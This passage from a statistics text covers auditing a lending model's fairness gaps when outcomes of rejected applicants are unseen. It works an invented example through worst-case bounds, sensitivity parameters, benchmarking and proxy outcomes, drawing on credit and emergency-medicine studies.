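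Suppose the auditor assumes that unfunded applicants with the same verdict would default at the same rate in both groups. Subtracting one group's bounds from the other's then no longer gives sharp bounds on the gap. The largest gap in the table requires all the flagged unfunded applicants in group A to default and none of those in group B, which this assumption rules out. The auditor must search over pairs of shared rates, one for flagged unfunded applicants and one for unflagged ones. The gap in true positive rates then lies between −0.097 and 0.258. At the lower end, about 39% of the flagged unfunded applicants would have defaulted and none of the unflagged ones. At the upper end, none of the flagged ones would have defaulted and about 57% of the unflagged ones.

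Under that assumption, [−0.568, 0.736] is still a valid range for the gap, but it is more than three times as wide as necessary. The narrower range depends on the assumption, which is a strong one about the two groups. If rival lenders had taken the safest applicants from only one group, the assumption would be false and the true gap could lie outside the narrower range.

Subtracting ranges can give bounds that are just as needlessly wide when an auditor compares two models on the same people. Suppose two models give the same verdict to everyone in group B except 20 of the unfunded applicants. Each model's accuracy has a range 0.50 wide, so subtracting one range from the other gives a range 1.00 wide. The true difference cannot exceed 0.02 in either direction, because the models are either both right or both wrong about everyone else, whatever the missing outcomes are. For this reason, Liu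 and colleagues use the same distribution of missing outcomes on both sides when they compare an existing decision rule with all the possible alternatives.

### Which group has the wider range

The range for accuracy is as wide as the share of people whose outcomes are unseen, so it is always wider for the group selected less often. Group B's range is two and a half times as wide as group A's. Auditors can therefore establish least about a group that lenders have mostly turned away, even if the model predicts its outcomes well.

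The width of the true positive rate's range depends on the number of unseen people per recorded defaulter. Group A has 200 unseen applicants and 80 recorded defaulters, a ratio of 2.5, and its range is 0.49 wide. In group B the ratio is 10 and the range is 0.81 wide. The less-selected group usually has the wider range, but a group with few missing outcomes can also have a very wide range if almost nobody in it has defaulted.

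When the outcome is rare, the bounds on the true positive rate can be very wide. Suppose a lender funds 1,000 of 3,000 applicants and 20 of them default. The model flagged 10 of those 20, and it flags 1,000 of the 2,000 unfunded applicants. The true positive rate could be as low as 10/1,020 or as high as 1,010/1,020, roughly 1% to 99%. The false positive rate has a narrower range because the lender has records of 980 applicants who repaid, compared with only 20 who defaulted, and the same 2,000 outcomes are missing. In the invented lender's data, too, the range for the group gap is narrower for false positive rates (0.56 wide) than for true positive rates (1.30 wide).

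Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, found a similar pattern on 14 standard fairness datasets. They examined how far three kinds of data problem, including selection, could distort comparisons between groups. Comparisons of the share of each group that a model flags were the most robust, and comparisons of outcome rates among people with the same verdict were the most fragile. In the lender's data, the share flagged involves no missing outcomes, while the range for the default rate among flagged applicants is nearly as wide as the range for the true positive rate. Fawkes and colleagues limited how serious each problem could be, but still found that realistic problems could produce "vacuously wide" ranges.

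### When the sign of the gap is settled

An auditor may care less about the size of the gap than about which group the model serves better. For accuracy, there is a simple test. Group A's lowest possible accuracy is the share of the group about whom the model is known to be right. Group B's highest possible accuracy is 1 minus the share about whom it is known to be wrong. Group A is certain to have the higher accuracy only if

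(share of A known to be right) + (share of B known to be wrong) > 1.

For the invented lender, the sum is 0.656 + 0.100 = 0.756. The test for group B gives 0.400 + 0.144 = 0.544. The gap between the groups could therefore be positive or negative.

No model can pass this test if the unseen shares of A and B add up to 1 or more. The test requires the share of A known to be right and the share of B known to be wrong to sum to more than 1, and neither can exceed the share of its group whose outcomes were seen. About two thirds of applications at the Australian bank ended without a loan, so the sign of an accuracy gap between two groups that were each funded at the bank's average rate could never be determined from its records alone.

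Even when only a small share of outcomes is unseen, the sign of the accuracy gap is uncertain unless the gap among the seen cases is large. That gap must be more than 11 percentage points if 10% of each group is unseen, and more than about 5 points if 5% is unseen. These thresholds don't allow for sampling error.

For the true positive rate, it also matters which unseen people the model flags. It is easiest to compare the number of defaulters flagged with the number missed. Group A is certain to have the higher rate if

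S_A / (M_A + U₀_A) > (S_B + U₁_B) / M_B.

In the example, the left side is 48/82 = 0.59 and the right side is 375/25 = 15. But if the model had flagged every unfunded applicant in group A and none in group B, unseen defaulters could only raise group A's rate above 0.60 and lower group B's below 0.50. The gap would then be at least +0.10 however many applicants were unseen. A model that flags the kinds of people a lender refuses will probably flag many unfunded applicants in both groups, so an auditor should not expect this pattern.

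An auditor also should not treat the two ends of a range as likely. The gap in true positive rates reaches 0.736 only if, among group B's applicants without loans, none of the 350 flagged ones would have defaulted and all 150 unflagged ones would have. Among the group's funded applicants, 25% of the flagged ones defaulted, compared with 6.25% of the unflagged ones. Such a reversal is hard to believe, but the records do not rule it out. To exclude it, the auditor has to assume a limit on how far the unseen default rates can depart from the recorded ones, such as a maximum ratio Γ between them.

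## Bounds that limit how different the unseen cases can be

An auditor can assume that unseen cases differ from similar seen cases by no more than a stated limit, which is a middle option between the worst-case bounds and the no-hidden-difference assumption. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) derives the bounds that follow from such a limit. It is the first version of their paper on robust design and evaluation, which they revised in November 2025.

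### The confounding function

For people with recorded characteristics x, let μ1(x) be the default rate among seen cases and π0(x) the share of cases that are unseen. The confounding function δ(x) is the unseen default rate minus the seen one:

δ(x) = P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y* = 1 | D = 1, X = x).

It is positive if the unseen cases are riskier. The true default rate μ*(x) is an average of the two rates, weighted by the shares of seen and unseen cases:

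μ*(x) = (1 − π0(x)) × μ1(x) + π0(x) × (μ1(x) + δ(x)) = μ1(x) + π0(x) × δ(x).

The data give μ1 and π0 but not δ. For the 100 applicants who share a file, μ1 is 0.10 and π0 is 0.4. In the cheaper-rivals story, δ is 0.025 − 0.10 = −0.075, so the true rate is 0.07. In the officer's-hunch story, δ is 0.15, so the true rate is 0.16.

Setting δ to zero gives the no-hidden-difference estimate, 0.10. With no restriction, the unseen rate can be anything from 0 to 1, so δ can range from −0.10 to 0.90. This gives the worst-case range of 0.06 to 0.46. Tighter limits on δ give a narrower range. These limits can vary with x and can come from several kinds of evidence, including substitute outcomes and instruments.

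The auditor bounds a performance measure the same way as in the worst case, but replaces the unseen default rates of 1 and 0 with the highest and lowest allowed values of δ.

### A limit on the ratio

The simplest limits are multiples of the seen rate. The auditor chooses a lower multiple L and an upper multiple Γ and assumes that

L × μ1(x) ≤ P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) ≤ Γ × μ1(x),

with the upper limit capped at 1, since no rate can exceed it. In terms of the confounding function, δ(x) lies between (L − 1) × μ1(x) and (Γ − 1) × μ1(x). If L and Γ are both 1, no hidden difference remains.

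Rambachan and colleagues present this approach as a formal version of what practitioners already do. Credit analysts have long scaled up the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate among rejected ones. In a 2018 study of bail, Kleinberg and co-authors tested a risk tool under several assumptions about how often detained defendants would have missed court compared with released ones.

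Using a multiple assumes that hidden differences can be larger where the default rate is higher. With Γ = 2, a 5% default rate can rise by 5 points and a 30% rate by 30 points. An auditor who thinks hidden risk adds about the same number of points everywhere should limit δ directly. The bound also depends on which outcome the auditor multiplies. Doubling a 5% default rate raises it to 10%, but halving the corresponding 95% repayment rate raises the default rate to 52.5%.

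### The invented lender with multiples from 1 to 2

Suppose the auditor believes the lender mostly turned away riskier applicants. Unfunded applicants would then default at least as often as funded applicants in the same group with the same verdict. The auditor also assumes they would default at most twice as often (L = 1, Γ = 2).

| Group | Verdict | Default rate, funded | Allowed rate, unfunded | Unseen defaults |
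|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flagged | 30% | 30% to 60% | 45 to 90 |
| A | Not flagged | 5% | 5% to 10% | 2.5 to 5 |
| B | Flagged | 25% | 25% to 50% | 87.5 to 175 |
| B | Not flagged | 6.25% | 6.25% to 12.5% | 9.4 to 18.8 |

Group A's true positive rate is lowest with 45 unseen defaults among flagged applicants and 5 among the others:

(48 + 45) / (48 + 45 + 32 + 5) = 93/130 = 0.715.

It is highest with 90 and 2.5, at 138/172.5 = 0.800. The same steps give [0.720, 0.853] for group B. The gap, A minus B, therefore lies between 0.715 − 0.853 = −0.138 and 0.800 − 0.720 = 0.080. This range is about a sixth as wide as the worst-case range of [−0.568, 0.736]. It is sharp because the auditor has limited the unseen rates in each group separately.

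The same limits apply to all four cells, but the multiple can differ from cell to cell. If it were the same in every cell, the gap would stay between about −0.037 and −0.032 as the multiple rose from 1 to 2. Almost all of the width of the bounds comes from the possibility that hidden risk is greater in some cells than in others. An auditor who scaled every default rate by 1.5 and then by 2 would see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the missing outcomes hardly matter to the comparison.

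### The breakdown value

At Γ = 1 the gap in true positive rates is −0.037, and at Γ = 2 its range includes zero. The breakdown value is the smallest Γ at which the range first reaches zero. To find it, the auditor sets group A's highest ratio of flagged to missed defaulters equal to group B's lowest:

(48 + 45Γ) / 34.5 = 112.5 / (25 + 9.375Γ).

The solution is Γ ≈ 1.27. If unfunded applicants could be 27% more likely to default than similar funded ones, the data no longer show which group has the higher true positive rate.

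| Measure | Gap at Γ = 1 | Gap, multiples from 1 to 2 | Breakdown value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | −0.037 | [−0.138, 0.080] | 1.27 |
| Default rate among flagged | +0.050 | [−0.144, 0.195] | 1.26 |
| Mean squared error | −0.020 | [−0.063, 0.0003] | 1.98 |
| Accuracy | +0.120 | [0.030, 0.175] | 2.34 |
| False positive rate | −0.147 | [−0.192, −0.077] | 2.89 |

Some conclusions hold under much larger hidden differences than others. If the multiples range from 1 to 2, the auditor can be certain that the model is less accurate for group B and that it flags a larger share of the people in that group who would have repaid. Without a limit on the missing outcomes, the auditor could establish neither.

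A breakdown value is the smallest hidden difference that could erase the gap, and a much larger difference might leave the gap intact. At Γ = 1.27, the gap in true positive rates reaches zero only if unfunded applicants default at 38% rather than the funded rate of 30% among those flagged in group A, and at 7.9% rather than 6.25% among those not flagged in group B, while the other two cells stay at their funded rates. If every unfunded applicant were 27% riskier, the gap would still be −0.037.

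The breakdown value also depends on L, so an auditor should report both. If unfunded applicants might be safer as well as riskier, so that L = 1/Γ, the breakdown value for the true positive rate falls from 1.27 to 1.13.

### Separate limits for each group

Rambachan and colleagues use the same L and Γ for both groups when they bound a performance gap. That is reasonable if the process that hid the outcomes worked in much the same way for both groups, but an auditor often has reason to doubt that it did.

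Suppose past loan officers held group B to a stricter standard by asking its applicants for extra documents and a second interview, and recorded none of this. Applicants with good alternatives borrowed elsewhere, while those without them stayed. Group B's unfunded applicants would then be safer than its funded ones, and their multiple would be below 1.

A stricter standard does not always have this effect. Suppose applicants with the same kind of file fall into three equally common types, with default rates of 8%, 10% and 30%, which the file does not show but the officers can tell apart. In group A they refuse only the riskiest type, so the seen rate is 9%, the unseen rate is 30% and the multiple is 3.3. In group B they accept only the safest type, so the rates are 8% and 20% and the multiple is 2.5. As long as officers refuse the riskiest people first, the unseen cases are riskier than the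 seen ones in both groups. The multiple falls below 1 only if the stricter standard drives away good risks more than bad ones.

The table shows how the range for the gap in true positive rates depends on these beliefs.

| Multiples, group A | Multiples, group B | Rate, group A | Rate, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 2 | [0.715, 0.800] | [0.720, 0.853] | [−0.138, 0.080] |
| 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | [0.715, 0.800] | [0.667, 0.791] | [−0.076, 0.133] |
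| 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | [0.715, 0.800] | [0.611, 0.871] | [−0.155, 0.189] |
| 0.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 2 | [0.656, 0.806] | [0.611, 0.871] | [−0.215, 0.195] |

In the second row, the auditor assumes that group B's unfunded applicants are safer than its funded ones. The range is about as wide as in the first row but lies 5 to 6 points higher, so most of it now favors group A. Both rows use the same records and differ only in the auditor's belief about how the lender used to treat group B, so an assumption about missing outcomes is partly an assumption about past discrimination. An auditor who sets L = 1 for everyone assumes that past decisions screened out worse risks in both groups, which may be the point in dispute. If the auditor does not know which assumption is true of group B, the third row is the honest choice.

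Equal default rates among the lender's funded applicants do not justify using the same limit for each group, because Valdrighi and colleagues showed that equality among accepted people need not extend to the whole population.

Even if the same limit suits both groups, it leaves more uncertainty about the group with fewer seen cases, as the worst-case bounds usually do. Among flagged applicants, the unseen share is 48% in group A and 78% in group B, so an error of 10 points in the unseen default rate moves the overall rate by 4.8 points in group A and 7.8 points in group B. Namkoong (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a different analysis in *Local Sensitivity Under Transport Restrictions*, where the sensitivity of an average outcome to hidden confounding grows with the average of 1/P(D = 1 | X). For the lender, this average is 1.3 in group A and 2.8 in group B.

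### Limits on selection

Much of the research on hidden confounding limits its effect on the past decision instead of the outcome. The best-known recent version is the marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. It uses the odds of selection, meaning the probability of being selected divided by the probability of not being selected. In the form that Rambachan and colleagues use, the odds among people with the same x and the same true outcome y can differ from the odds among everyone with that x by at most a factor Λ:

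1/Λ ≤ [P(D = 1 | x, Y* = y) / P(D = 0 | x, Y* = y)] ÷ [P(D = 1 | x) / P(D = 0 | x)] ≤ Λ.

In the story of the officer's hunch, 60 of the 100 applicants got loans, so the odds of getting one were 60/40 = 1.5. Of the 16 who defaulted or would have, 6 got loans, so their odds were 6/10 = 0.6. The ratio of their odds to the overall odds is 0.6/1.5 = 0.4, or 1/2.5. The default rate among the unseen cases, 25%, is also 2.5 times the 10% rate among the seen cases.

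The two numbers match because of Bayes' rule, by which the ratio of odds equals

P(Y* = y | D = 1, x) / P(Y* = y | D = 0, x).

For defaulters, this ratio is the default rate among seen cases divided by the default rate among unseen cases. A limit of Λ on selection therefore implies a limit on outcomes with L = 1/Λ and Γ = Λ. For the invented lender, Λ = 2 gives [−0.215, 0.195], the last row of the table above.

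The translation can lose information when the outcome is common, because the marginal sensitivity model also limits the repayment rate. Suppose 80% of seen cases default and Λ is 2. The limit on the default rate alone allows an unseen default rate from 40% to 100%. But the unseen repayment rate must also lie between half and twice the seen rate of 20%, so the unseen default rate must lie between 60% and 90%. This second limit adds nothing for the lender's funded cells, where default rates are at most 30%. The two approaches are not equivalent, because a limit on default rates restricts selection only among people who would default.

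Rosenbaum's model, which dates from the 1980s, compares the odds of selection for two people with the same recorded characteristics who differ in the hidden factor, here the true outcome. In the same story, 54 of the 84 applicants who repaid or would have repaid got loans, which is odds of 54/30 = 1.8. That is 3 times the odds for defaulters, so the story needs a factor of 3 in Rosenbaum's model but only 2.5 in Tan's. (Rosenbaum calls this factor Γ as well, so an auditor should check which Γ a paper means.)

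Rambachan and colleagues prove that a Rosenbaum factor R also implies that the default rate in unseen cases is between 1/R and R times the rate in seen cases. These limits are looser than necessary, because with a yes-or-no outcome Rosenbaum's model limits the odds of default. If 30% of seen cases default and R is 2, the odds can rise from 3/7 to 6/7, which is a rate of 46%, whereas doubling the rate would allow 60%. For the invented lender, using the exact limits narrows the gap's range from [−0.215, 0.195] to [−0.177, 0.141].

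To limit selection, an auditor must judge how much a person's hidden risk changed their chance of getting a loan, whereas to limit outcomes, the auditor must judge how much more often people without loans would have defaulted than similar borrowers. Rambachan and colleagues prefer to limit outcomes because human decisions are hard to model, while lenders and courts already think in terms of risk. Their argument is persuasive for loans, where selection depends on both an officer and an applicant.

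A limit on selection is better if the model's auditor knows the selection rule. Suppose a tax authority picks returns for audit at random, with a probability between 2% and 4% that depends on confidential tips. Whatever the tips contain, the odds of a tax audit differ between returns by a factor of at most about 2. The model's auditor can set the limit without judging how much tax the unaudited people owe.

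### Choosing Γ

Analysts cannot learn Γ from the data, for the same reason that they cannot test the no-hidden-difference assumption. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, which uses the marginal sensitivity model to choose who should receive a program, leaves the choice of Λ to policymakers' prior beliefs. Researchers disagree about whether such a number must have a real-world interpretation, and *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) describes both positions. Masten and Poirier, following Rosenbaum, argue that an analyst need not always interpret it, since the point is that the baseline assumption may fail for some reason. Heckman argued in 2000 that this kind of analysis would have more influence if it rested on explicit economic models. For an audit, Heckman's position seems stronger, because a breakdown value of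 1.27 helps a regulator only if someone can argue that it is large or small.

One way to give Γ a meaning is to name a possible hidden factor and work out its effect. Suppose the factor is something a person either has or lacks, and that it accounts for the whole hidden difference. Then

δ = (default rate with the factor − default rate without it) × (share of unseen cases with it − share of seen cases with it).

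For group B's flagged applicants, the factor could be a cheaper offer from a rival lender. Suppose that applicants with such an offer default at 10% and the others at 30%, and that 25% of the funded applicants and 70% of the unfunded ones had an offer. The funded rate is then 25%, which matches the lender's records. The confounding function is (0.10 − 0.30) × (0.70 − 0.25) = −0.09, so the unfunded rate is 16% and the multiple is 0.64. An auditor could check some of these assumptions by surveying applicants or looking at rivals' prices.

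Outcomes from another source can also help in choosing Γ, but a raw comparison of outcome rates does not give its value directly. Monedo's randomly approved borrowers fell behind 1.7 times as often as its normal ones, but part of that difference came from recorded characteristics, which the auditor adjusts for before applying Γ. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) makes a more careful comparison in a study of job training. It uses the random assignment of eligibility to compute separate bounds, then calculates how large Λ must be before the sensitivity model's bounds are more conservative than these.

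### Benchmarking against recorded characteristics

Researchers often choose a limit by benchmarking. They treat a recorded characteristic as if it were hidden and calculate how large the limit would have to be to allow for it.

The invented lender's records contain one characteristic besides group, the model's verdict. When the auditor uses the verdict, the corrected default rates for unfunded applicants are 23.75% in group A and 19.4% in group B. An auditor without it would see only that 10% of funded applicants defaulted in each group, and would therefore have needed a Γ of about 2.4 for group A and 1.9 for group B, both far above the breakdown value of 1.27 for the true positive rate.

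*Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) limits hidden confounding to some multiple of the measured confounding. In the lender example, the verdict explains an excess of 137.5% in group A and 93.75% in group B, and the unseen rate could exceed the seen rate by up to a chosen fraction of that excess. The range for the gap in true positive rates reaches zero at a fraction of about 0.22, so a hidden factor roughly a fifth as strong as the verdict could erase the gap. This fraction is easier to discuss than 1.27 alone, and the method gives each group its own limit.

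There are many ways to benchmark with real files. *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes* (2025) leaves out several characteristics at a time and averages the results over sets of the same size. *Automatic debiased machine learning and sensitivity analysis for sample selection models* (2026) separates three things that a single Γ combines: how much a characteristic adds to the prediction of the outcome, how strongly it is associated with selection, and how closely those two effects align. The separation is useful because a characteristic that predicts default very well can still give a benchmark near 1 if it is equally common among seen and unseen cases.

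The main objection to benchmarking is that recorded characteristics need not resemble hidden ones. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) warns that benchmarks do not bound the real hidden factor unless the researcher makes the strong assumption that it is interchangeable with the recorded ones. In the marginal sensitivity model, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (2025), the analyst must assume that omitting the hidden factor causes the same worst-case error for an individual as omitting the recorded one. The same paper describes benchmarking as most useful when researchers have firm beliefs about what kinds of characteristics drove selection.

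Benchmarks can also be too small. If a lender's file contains both income and occupation, leaving out income may change little because occupation carries much of the same information, but a hidden factor may have no such substitute. The benchmark also relies on the data whose weakness it is supposed to measure. The 23.75% figure for group A rests on the no-hidden-difference assumption.

Cinelli and Hazlett, who developed a widely used sensitivity method for regression, showed that the omitted factor can distort informal benchmarks even when the analyst has correctly judged its relative strength. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) gives an example of similar problems with informal benchmarks for its own sensitivity parameters. Cinelli and Hazlett proposed a correction, which *Benchmarking the Unobserved* (Popdonchev, 2026) tested in simulations with a known hidden factor.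 When the five recorded characteristics were equally strong, the corrected method's bound contained the true bias in nearly every trial as long as the hidden factor was weak. That share fell below 95% when the hidden factor was about 80% as strong as the recorded characteristics, and to 50% when it was about 94% as strong.

This happened partly because a stronger hidden factor made the outcome more variable. Each recorded characteristic then explained a smaller share of the variation, so the benchmark shrank slightly while the bias grew. The summary statistics an analyst would normally report looked more reassuring as the bound failed. Popdonchev studied a method that measures a hidden factor's strength as a share of variance, so these thresholds do not apply to Γ. But any benchmark protects only against hidden factors no stronger than the characteristic it is based on, and the data do not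 show whether the real hidden factor is stronger.

In a comparison between groups, the direction of the hidden difference can matter as much as its size. In the lender's records, unfunded applicants in both groups look riskier based on the verdict, so benchmarking on it suggests multiples above 1. But a rival's cheaper offer or a discouraging second interview would push group B's multiple below 1, and benchmarks based on the verdict would not reveal that possibility.

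## Narrowing the bounds with a substitute outcome seen for everyone

Substitute outcomes (called proxy outcomes in the literature) are recorded for both seen and unseen cases. For example, after a bank refuses a mortgage, a credit report may still show whether the applicant kept up with credit card payments. A hospital that didn't test a patient may still learn whether the patient collapsed a week later. Such outcomes give the auditor some evidence about the unseen cases themselves, which benchmarking on recorded characteristics cannot provide.

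### From agreement to bounds

Write Ỹ for the substitute, equal to 1 if the applicant defaulted on the card. Among borrowers the auditor sees both outcomes and can count how often they match. Rambachan and colleagues assume that, for people with the same recorded characteristics, the match is equally frequent among the unseen:

P(Y* = Ỹ | D = 0, X = x) = P(Y* = Ỹ | D = 1, X = x) = γ.

This γ is an agreement rate and is unrelated to the multiple Γ. The auditor also knows m, the share of unseen people whose substitute outcome is 1.

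Suppose γ = 0.95 and m = 0.20 for 100 applicants whose loan outcomes are unseen. Then 20 defaulted on a card, and the card and loan outcomes would differ for five of the 100. The number who would have defaulted on the loan is 15 if all five defaulted on the card but would have repaid the loan, and 25 if all five paid the card but would have defaulted on the loan. The loan default rate for this group is therefore in [0.15, 0.25].

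With γ = 0.90 and m = 0.10, every 100 people include ten card defaulters and ten wrong answers. The wrong answers could cancel all ten card defaults or add ten more defaults, so the range is [0, 0.20].

In general, let b be the share of false alarms and c the share of misses, so that b + c = 1 − γ. The true rate among the unseen is

m − b + c = m + (1 − γ) − 2b.

It is lowest when b is as large as possible. False alarms can exceed neither the number of card defaults nor the number of wrong answers, so the largest b is the smaller of m and 1 − γ. The rate is highest when b is as small as possible. That is zero unless m is greater than γ, in which case there are too few card payers to account for all the wrong answers and b must be at least m − γ. Substituting these values gives

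|1 − γ − m| ≤ P(Y* = 1 | D = 0, X = x) ≤ 1 − |γ − m|.

Subtracting the seen default rate μ1(x) from both ends gives limits on the confounding function δ(x), and the rest of the calculation is the same as before.

Rambachan and colleagues give a simpler version in their main text, from 1 − γ − m to 1 − γ + m, for cases where γ + m is at most 1 and m is at most γ. The general version is in an appendix. The first condition matters in practice. For γ = 0.95 and m = 0.20, the simpler lower limit is −0.15, which is no use to the auditor, while the correct one is 0.15.

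### The invented lender with credit card records

Suppose the invented lender buys card records for all 2,000 applicants. In each group, card and loan outcomes agree for 95% of funded applicants, whether or not the model flagged them. Among unfunded applicants in both groups, 20% of those flagged and 5% of the others defaulted on a card. If card and loan outcomes would agree equally often for unfunded applicants, then 15% to 25% of those flagged and 0 to 10% of the others would have defaulted on the loan.

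In group A, this means 22.5 to 37.5 unseen defaults among the 150 flagged applicants and 0 to 5 among the 50 others. The lowest true positive rate is (48 + 22.5) / (48 + 22.5 + 32 + 5) = 0.656, and the highest is 85.5/117.5 = 0.728.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap with card records | Gap with no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | [0.656, 0.728] | [0.660, 0.818] | [−0.162, 0.068] | [−0.568, 0.736] |
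| Accuracy | [0.724, 0.744] | [0.588, 0.638] | [0.086, 0.156] | [−0.244, 0.456] |

The card records show that the model is more accurate for group A, but not which group has the higher true positive rate. Flagged applicants in group A defaulted at 30% when funded, so an unseen default rate of 15% to 25% is 0.5 to 0.83 times that rate. Because this range is below 1, an auditor who had set L = 1, believing that the lender turned away the riskier people, would have to give up either that belief or the equal-agreement assumption.

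### Substitutes in mortgage lending and emergency medicine

Two large studies have used substitute outcomes, but neither computed these bounds. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) asked whether VantageScore 3.0, a widely used American credit score, predicts default less well for minority and low-income mortgage applicants. They had credit reports for about 20 million accepted and 27 million rejected applicants. They counted an applicant as rejected if a mortgage lender had pulled their credit report and no new mortgage appeared within three quarters.

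As a substitute for mortgage default, they used whether an applicant fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity line within two years of applying. Their main results use this outcome for all applicants, accepted or not. The area under the ROC curve was 0.863 for non-minority and 0.805 for minority applicants, and 0.868 for higher-income and 0.787 for low-income applicants. These are gaps in predicting default on other credit rather than on mortgages.

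Blattner and Nelson attributed roughly half of each gap to the contents of the credit files, because disadvantaged applicants more often had short histories, few accounts or past defaults. Training a separate model for each group barely changed the gaps. As a check, they also estimated a structural model of mortgage lending, which gave differences of similar size.

They also estimated mortgage default itself for rejected applicants, assuming that accepted and rejected applicants with the same record on other credit, and on the same side of a score cutoff, would default on a mortgage equally often. This assumption yields a single estimate. Among rejected applicants scoring above a cutoff of 620, they estimated that 93% of non-minority applicants and 86% of minority applicants would have repaid.

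Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, used patients' later health to judge whether doctors were missing heart attacks. They studied 246,265 emergency visits to a large hospital, 2.9% of which led to a stress test or cardiac catheterization. They trained a model on tested patients to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, then applied it to untested patients.

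Taken at face value, the predictions implied 2,738 positive tests among the high-risk untested patients in the evaluation sample, about ten times the 266 that doctors had found there. Mullainathan and Obermeyer did not believe this figure, because doctors have information that the model lacks, such as electrocardiograms. When the researchers added the electrocardiogram to the model for patients who had one, predicted risk fell for 97.5% of them, so the no-hidden-difference assumption was badly wrong.

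They looked instead at three outcomes within 30 days: death, a dangerous heart rhythm, or a late diagnosis confirmed by a blood test. At least one occurred after 1.1% of untested visits overall and 15.6% of those in the model's highest-risk bin. Clinical guidelines recommend considering a test at 2%. Doctors had therefore left some high-risk patients untested, even though the model overestimated how many. As further evidence, high-risk patients who happened to arrive during shifts that tested more were about a third less likely to die within a year.

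This use of a substitute is more cautious than a bound because the researchers compared the event rate with a threshold and did not fill in the missing diagnoses. Their demographic comparisons concern doctors' testing decisions. At a given predicted risk, doctors were somewhat more likely to test women and older patients, and somewhat less likely to test Hispanic patients.

An auditor could not simply add the equal-agreement assumption to such data. A positive test usually leads to a stent, which is meant to prevent the events that serve as the substitute. A tested patient with a blocked artery may therefore stay well while an untested patient with the same blockage does not, so agreement among the tested is a poor guide to agreement among the untested. The assumption is doubtful whenever the past decision changes the substitute.

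### What a high agreement rate can hide

In Blattner and Nelson's data, default on other credit agreed with mortgage default for 93.6% of accepted applicants. Only 5.6% of them defaulted on the mortgage, so recording no default for anyone would have agreed slightly more often, 94.4% of the time.

Narrow bounds are not evidence that the substitute is informative. A column of zeros carries no information, yet it gives m = 0 and γ = 1 − μ1(x), so both limits equal μ1(x), the estimate that assumes no hidden difference.

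However, agreement depends on how common default is. Among accepted applicants, only 35% of those who defaulted on their mortgages had a bad record on other credit, while 97% of those who repaid had a clean one. If the same percentages held among rejected applicants and a quarter of them would have defaulted, agreement would be about 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.75 × 0.97 = 0.82. Agreement was already lower in the accepted group that defaulted more. It was 94% for non-minority applicants, 5% of whom defaulted on their mortgages, and 89% for minority applicants, 10% of whom did.

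"The substitute works equally well among the unseen" can mean at least three things, which give very different answers. Blattner and Nelson report that 22% of rejected non-minority applicants and 32% of rejected minority applicants defaulted on other credit. The table combines those figures with Blattner and Nelson's counts for accepted applicants to calculate how many rejected applicants would have defaulted on a mortgage.

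| What is the same for accepted and rejected applicants | Non-minority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| How often the two outcomes agree | 16% to 28% | 21% to 43% |
| The mortgage default rate among people with, and without, a default on other credit | 12% | 19% |
| The rate of default on other credit among mortgage defaulters, and among mortgage repayers | 60% | 81% |

No two rows are compatible. The last is hard to believe, and the second is close to what Blattner and Nelson assumed. The rows are calculated for whole groups, whereas the equal-agreement assumption applies only among people with the same file, where accepted and rejected applicants should be more alike. Still, an auditor who relies on this assumption should explain why agreement would stay the same if the unseen cases are riskier, which is usually the worry that prompted the audit.

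(For both groups γ + m is well above 1. Rambachan and colleagues remark that this substitute meets the conditions for their simpler formula on average, but on these figures it does not, and the simpler formula would discard the lower limits of 16% and 21%.)

### A false gap from unequal access to credit

Comparisons between groups have a further weakness, because the substitute may fail more often for one group than another. People can't default on credit they don't have, and 9% of Blattner and Nelson's rejected applicants had no credit product on file, rising to 13% among those rejected for a loan to buy a home. The substitute may also miss defaults on payday loans, because payday lenders often don't report to the main credit bureaus. Blattner and Nelson added payday records to their prediction models and found that the group differences did not shrink, which is some reassurance about the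 missing payday loans.

Health records are incomplete in a similar way. Apart from deaths, Mullainathan and Obermeyer could see later heart problems only in patients who returned to the same health system. A group that tends to seek care elsewhere, or not at all, will look healthier than it is.

Suppose an audit compares two groups, C and E, each with 1,000 applicants whom a model flags as risky. In each group, the lender funded 500 applicants, of whom 100 defaulted. Of the 500 it didn't fund, 150 would have defaulted. The true default rate among flagged applicants is 25% in both groups, so the gap is zero.

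Card and loan outcomes agree for 96% of funded applicants in each group. In group C, every unfunded applicant has a card, and 30% default on it. Their unseen loan default rate is bounded between 26% and 34%, and the rate for all flagged applicants between 23% and 27%.

In group E, half of the unfunded applicants have no card. Those with a card behave exactly like group C, but the file records a zero for everyone else, so the recorded card default rate is only 15%. An auditor who applies the 96% agreement here gets a default rate of 11% to 19% for the unseen outcomes, and 15.5% to 19.5% for all flagged applicants. The gap, C minus E, then appears to be between 3.5 and 11.5 percentage points. This range excludes the true gap, and the auditor would wrongly report that the model flags too many safe people in group E.

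The actual agreement among group E's unfunded applicants is 83%, because a zero is wrong for the 30% of cardless people who would have defaulted. With that figure, the bounds on the gap are −3 and 16 points, a range that includes zero. But nobody can observe the 83%, because it depends on the missing loan outcomes. Using a separate agreement rate for each group would not have helped, because both groups' rates were 96% among funded applicants.

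The auditor can see who has no card, and should treat the substitute as missing for them instead of recording a zero. If the 250 cardless applicants in group E could default at any rate from 0 to 100%, the group's overall rate is between 16.5% and 43.5%, and the gap is between −20.5 and 10.5 points. For cardholders, the auditor can repeat the calculation over a range of agreement rates. With m = 0.20, allowing agreement among those whose outcomes are unseen to range from 90% to 95% widens the range for their default rate from [0.15, 0.25] to [0.10, 0.30].

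## Narrowing the bounds with randomly assigned decision makers

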